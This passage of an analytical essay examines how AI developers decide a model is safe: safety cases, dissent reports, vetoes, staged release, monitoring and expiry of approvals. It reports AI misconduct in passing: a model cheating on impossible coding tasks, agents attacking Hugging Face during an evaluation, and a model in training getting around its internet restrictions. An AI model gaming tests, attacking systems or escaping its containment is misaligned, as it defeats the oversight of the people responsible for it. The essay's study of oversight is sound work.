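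Bowkis and colleagues respond directly to the last of these. Models' ability to write well does little to support it, because people can judge writing fairly reliably, which allows training on their feedback to work. The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' main concern either, because people had chosen the benchmarks and decided what good results would mean.

Developers do get some feedback before a catastrophe, which may be the best reply to the claim that alignment has no safe way to learn from errors. The incidents of 2026 exposed faults in safety assessments while the companies could still correct them. This weakens the claim, at least for current models, but it is less reassuring about a model so capable that its first serious error would leave no chance for correction.

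Bowkis and colleagues describe how an overconfident assessment could arise, but they do not estimate how likely one is. Their examples from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, mostly involve errors that people can catch. To help measure the danger, they suggest testing the assessment process with planted errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. They also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could check properly.

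### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out the whole argument for a declaration in one place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to the same model with access to a company's servers.

A good safety case shows how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, so readers can check the reasoning more easily than they could from a list of good test scores. If the argument is that a model can't escape its test environment, readers can ask who tried to break the environment and how hard they tried. They can also see where two arguments depend on the same assumption.

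On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge unpredictably and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a case would cover the training itself, the barriers that contain the model and the live monitoring of its behaviour. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case would then write a dissent report on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to reply.

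The dissent report is probably the best part of the proposal. People who want to continue a training run will tend to collect evidence that supports continuing, so someone else has to collect the evidence against it. The report could still become a formality if dissenters had too little time or worried about their careers.

Requiring a case before training continues also addresses risks that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a case required only before release would have come too late. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express.

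OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further. It says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases. The first safety cases are probably well short of those in aviation, because OpenAI had only seven weeks to reach a standard it had called aspirational. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* in the newsletter thezvi, doubted whether the September proposal would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

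A safety case depends on the quality of the research behind it. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent verification is unlikely to exceed 28%. Navaie proposes a code of eight research principles, with rules against gaming it. The code aims to make safety claims easier to audit and deliberately does not certify any system as safe.

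A safety case can also become outdated because the system has changed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that an AI agent with lasting memory can become less safe over many sessions, for example by storing a misleading instruction and later treating it as established knowledge. They want safety cases to report measurements taken over time under realistic working conditions. Their article offers a framework rather than new data, but its advice fits the incidents of 2026, in which agents went wrong during long tasks.

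### Who should make the decision

Whoever decides whether to declare success should not gain from the declaration. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. The September guidelines add a veto for each of several senior people, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

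Vetoes make a false declaration less likely but also block some safe systems. If three reviewers each caught half of all bad safety cases, independently of one another, their vetoes would together stop about 88%. If each also wrongly rejected 10% of good cases, they would block 27% of those. In practice the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so their vetoes probably stop fewer than 88% of bad cases.

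The guidelines also hold leaders accountable, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and for responding to incidents. This should encourage care, but it could also discourage people from reporting incidents, as happened in India when health officials who reported smallpox risked being transferred. OpenAI could make this less likely by rewarding leaders whose teams find and report problems early.

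Outside assessors have less to gain from a good result, but they need access. Apollo's agreement provides for a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These are fairly good terms for an assessment, but the newsletter argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements also leave the decision to declare success with OpenAI.

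Staff who could challenge a safety case need some protection too. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but in either case a dissent report is worth little if its author expects to suffer for writing it.

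An independent body can also be too cautious. If officials would take the blame for a disaster but lose nothing by delay, they will behave as if D were zero and never approve anything. The best arrangement is probably a body that answers publicly both for approving too early and for delaying too long.

### Standing down in stages

Once the evidence passes the threshold, planners should reduce protection gradually and keep monitoring the results. Each step tests whether the good results depended on the protection just removed. Sri Lanka ended most of its spraying at once, then failed to reverse the decision when malaria returned.

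The rule of three can guide how large the steps should be. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. People should then be ready for up to about 30 failures if the next stage has 10,000 tasks, or up to about 3,000 if the developer jumps straight to a million.

OpenAI had some success with this approach in 2026. It gave some of its staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session, replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and that it judged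 everything they missed to be minor. The replay was a necessary test, but it shows only that the monitor works on known failures, not whether it would catch unknown ones.

A staged release protects people only from what happens within the stages. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Stages also offer little protection against an irreversible failure, since even a small first stage might cause it.

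Surveillance has to continue throughout, and it costs money. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After a quiet year, a manager looking for savings may well cut monitoring first.

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because if staff could continue until someone proved the danger was real, a busy team could carry on by not investigating. But false alarms interrupt legitimate work, and if they happen often, staff may learn to dismiss alerts within the half hour.

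### Expiry dates and withdrawal

A declaration should expire unless someone renews it, because evidence about AI systems becomes outdated. The decision threshold can help set the expiry date. Suppose the threshold is 99% confidence and a declaration starts at 99.9%. Each month brings a 0.1% chance that some unnoticed change, such as a new tool or a new way to get around the safeguards, has made the system unsafe. Confidence drops below the threshold after about nine months. If the monthly chance is 0.5%, that happens in less than two months.

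OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles risks from its most capable models under Californian and European law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the European rules to reconsider its safety reports on those models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. These triggers are probably more important than the six-month limit, because OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, several models could come out between six-month reviews.

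The tests need expiry dates as well. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes oversight that includes checking whether its own tests are failing. Issues in Science and Technology lists four warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems that become hard to tell apart, scores that rise without better results in real use, and test material that turns up in training data. Every major test would lapse unless reviewers showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. Using several evaluators with different incentives would make it harder for one company to influence them all.

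This proposal is sensible, and a regulator could adopt most of it now, but the argument for it goes too far in places. An ordinary AI model doesn't learn permanently from a test unless developers use the results in training or to choose between versions, so the claim that models absorb a test's lessons while taking it is too strong. Developers can therefore slow the decay in the tests' usefulness by keeping some in reserve.

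The warning signs are also proxies. Scores that reach the maximum may mean that a test has stopped working or that the models have become safer, and only a fresh test can show which. The sign about real use is the most valuable, but it depends on good monitoring after release. A sunset clause can fail unnoticed if reviewers renew every test by default. Requiring them to check each test against a new set of planted faults before renewing it would make default renewal harder.

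Certain events should automatically withdraw a declaration of success, because people who have announced a success are reluctant to take it back. The September guidelines require OpenAI to immediately activate its plan for pausing all related training runs if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

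Such a system helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January attack, so a faster switch would have made no difference. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. Developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers, so a fault can spread before anyone finds it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its records to show every such use of a misaligned model so that staff can remove the effects. Without those records, OpenAI could withdraw approval of one model but keep relying on others that had learned from it.
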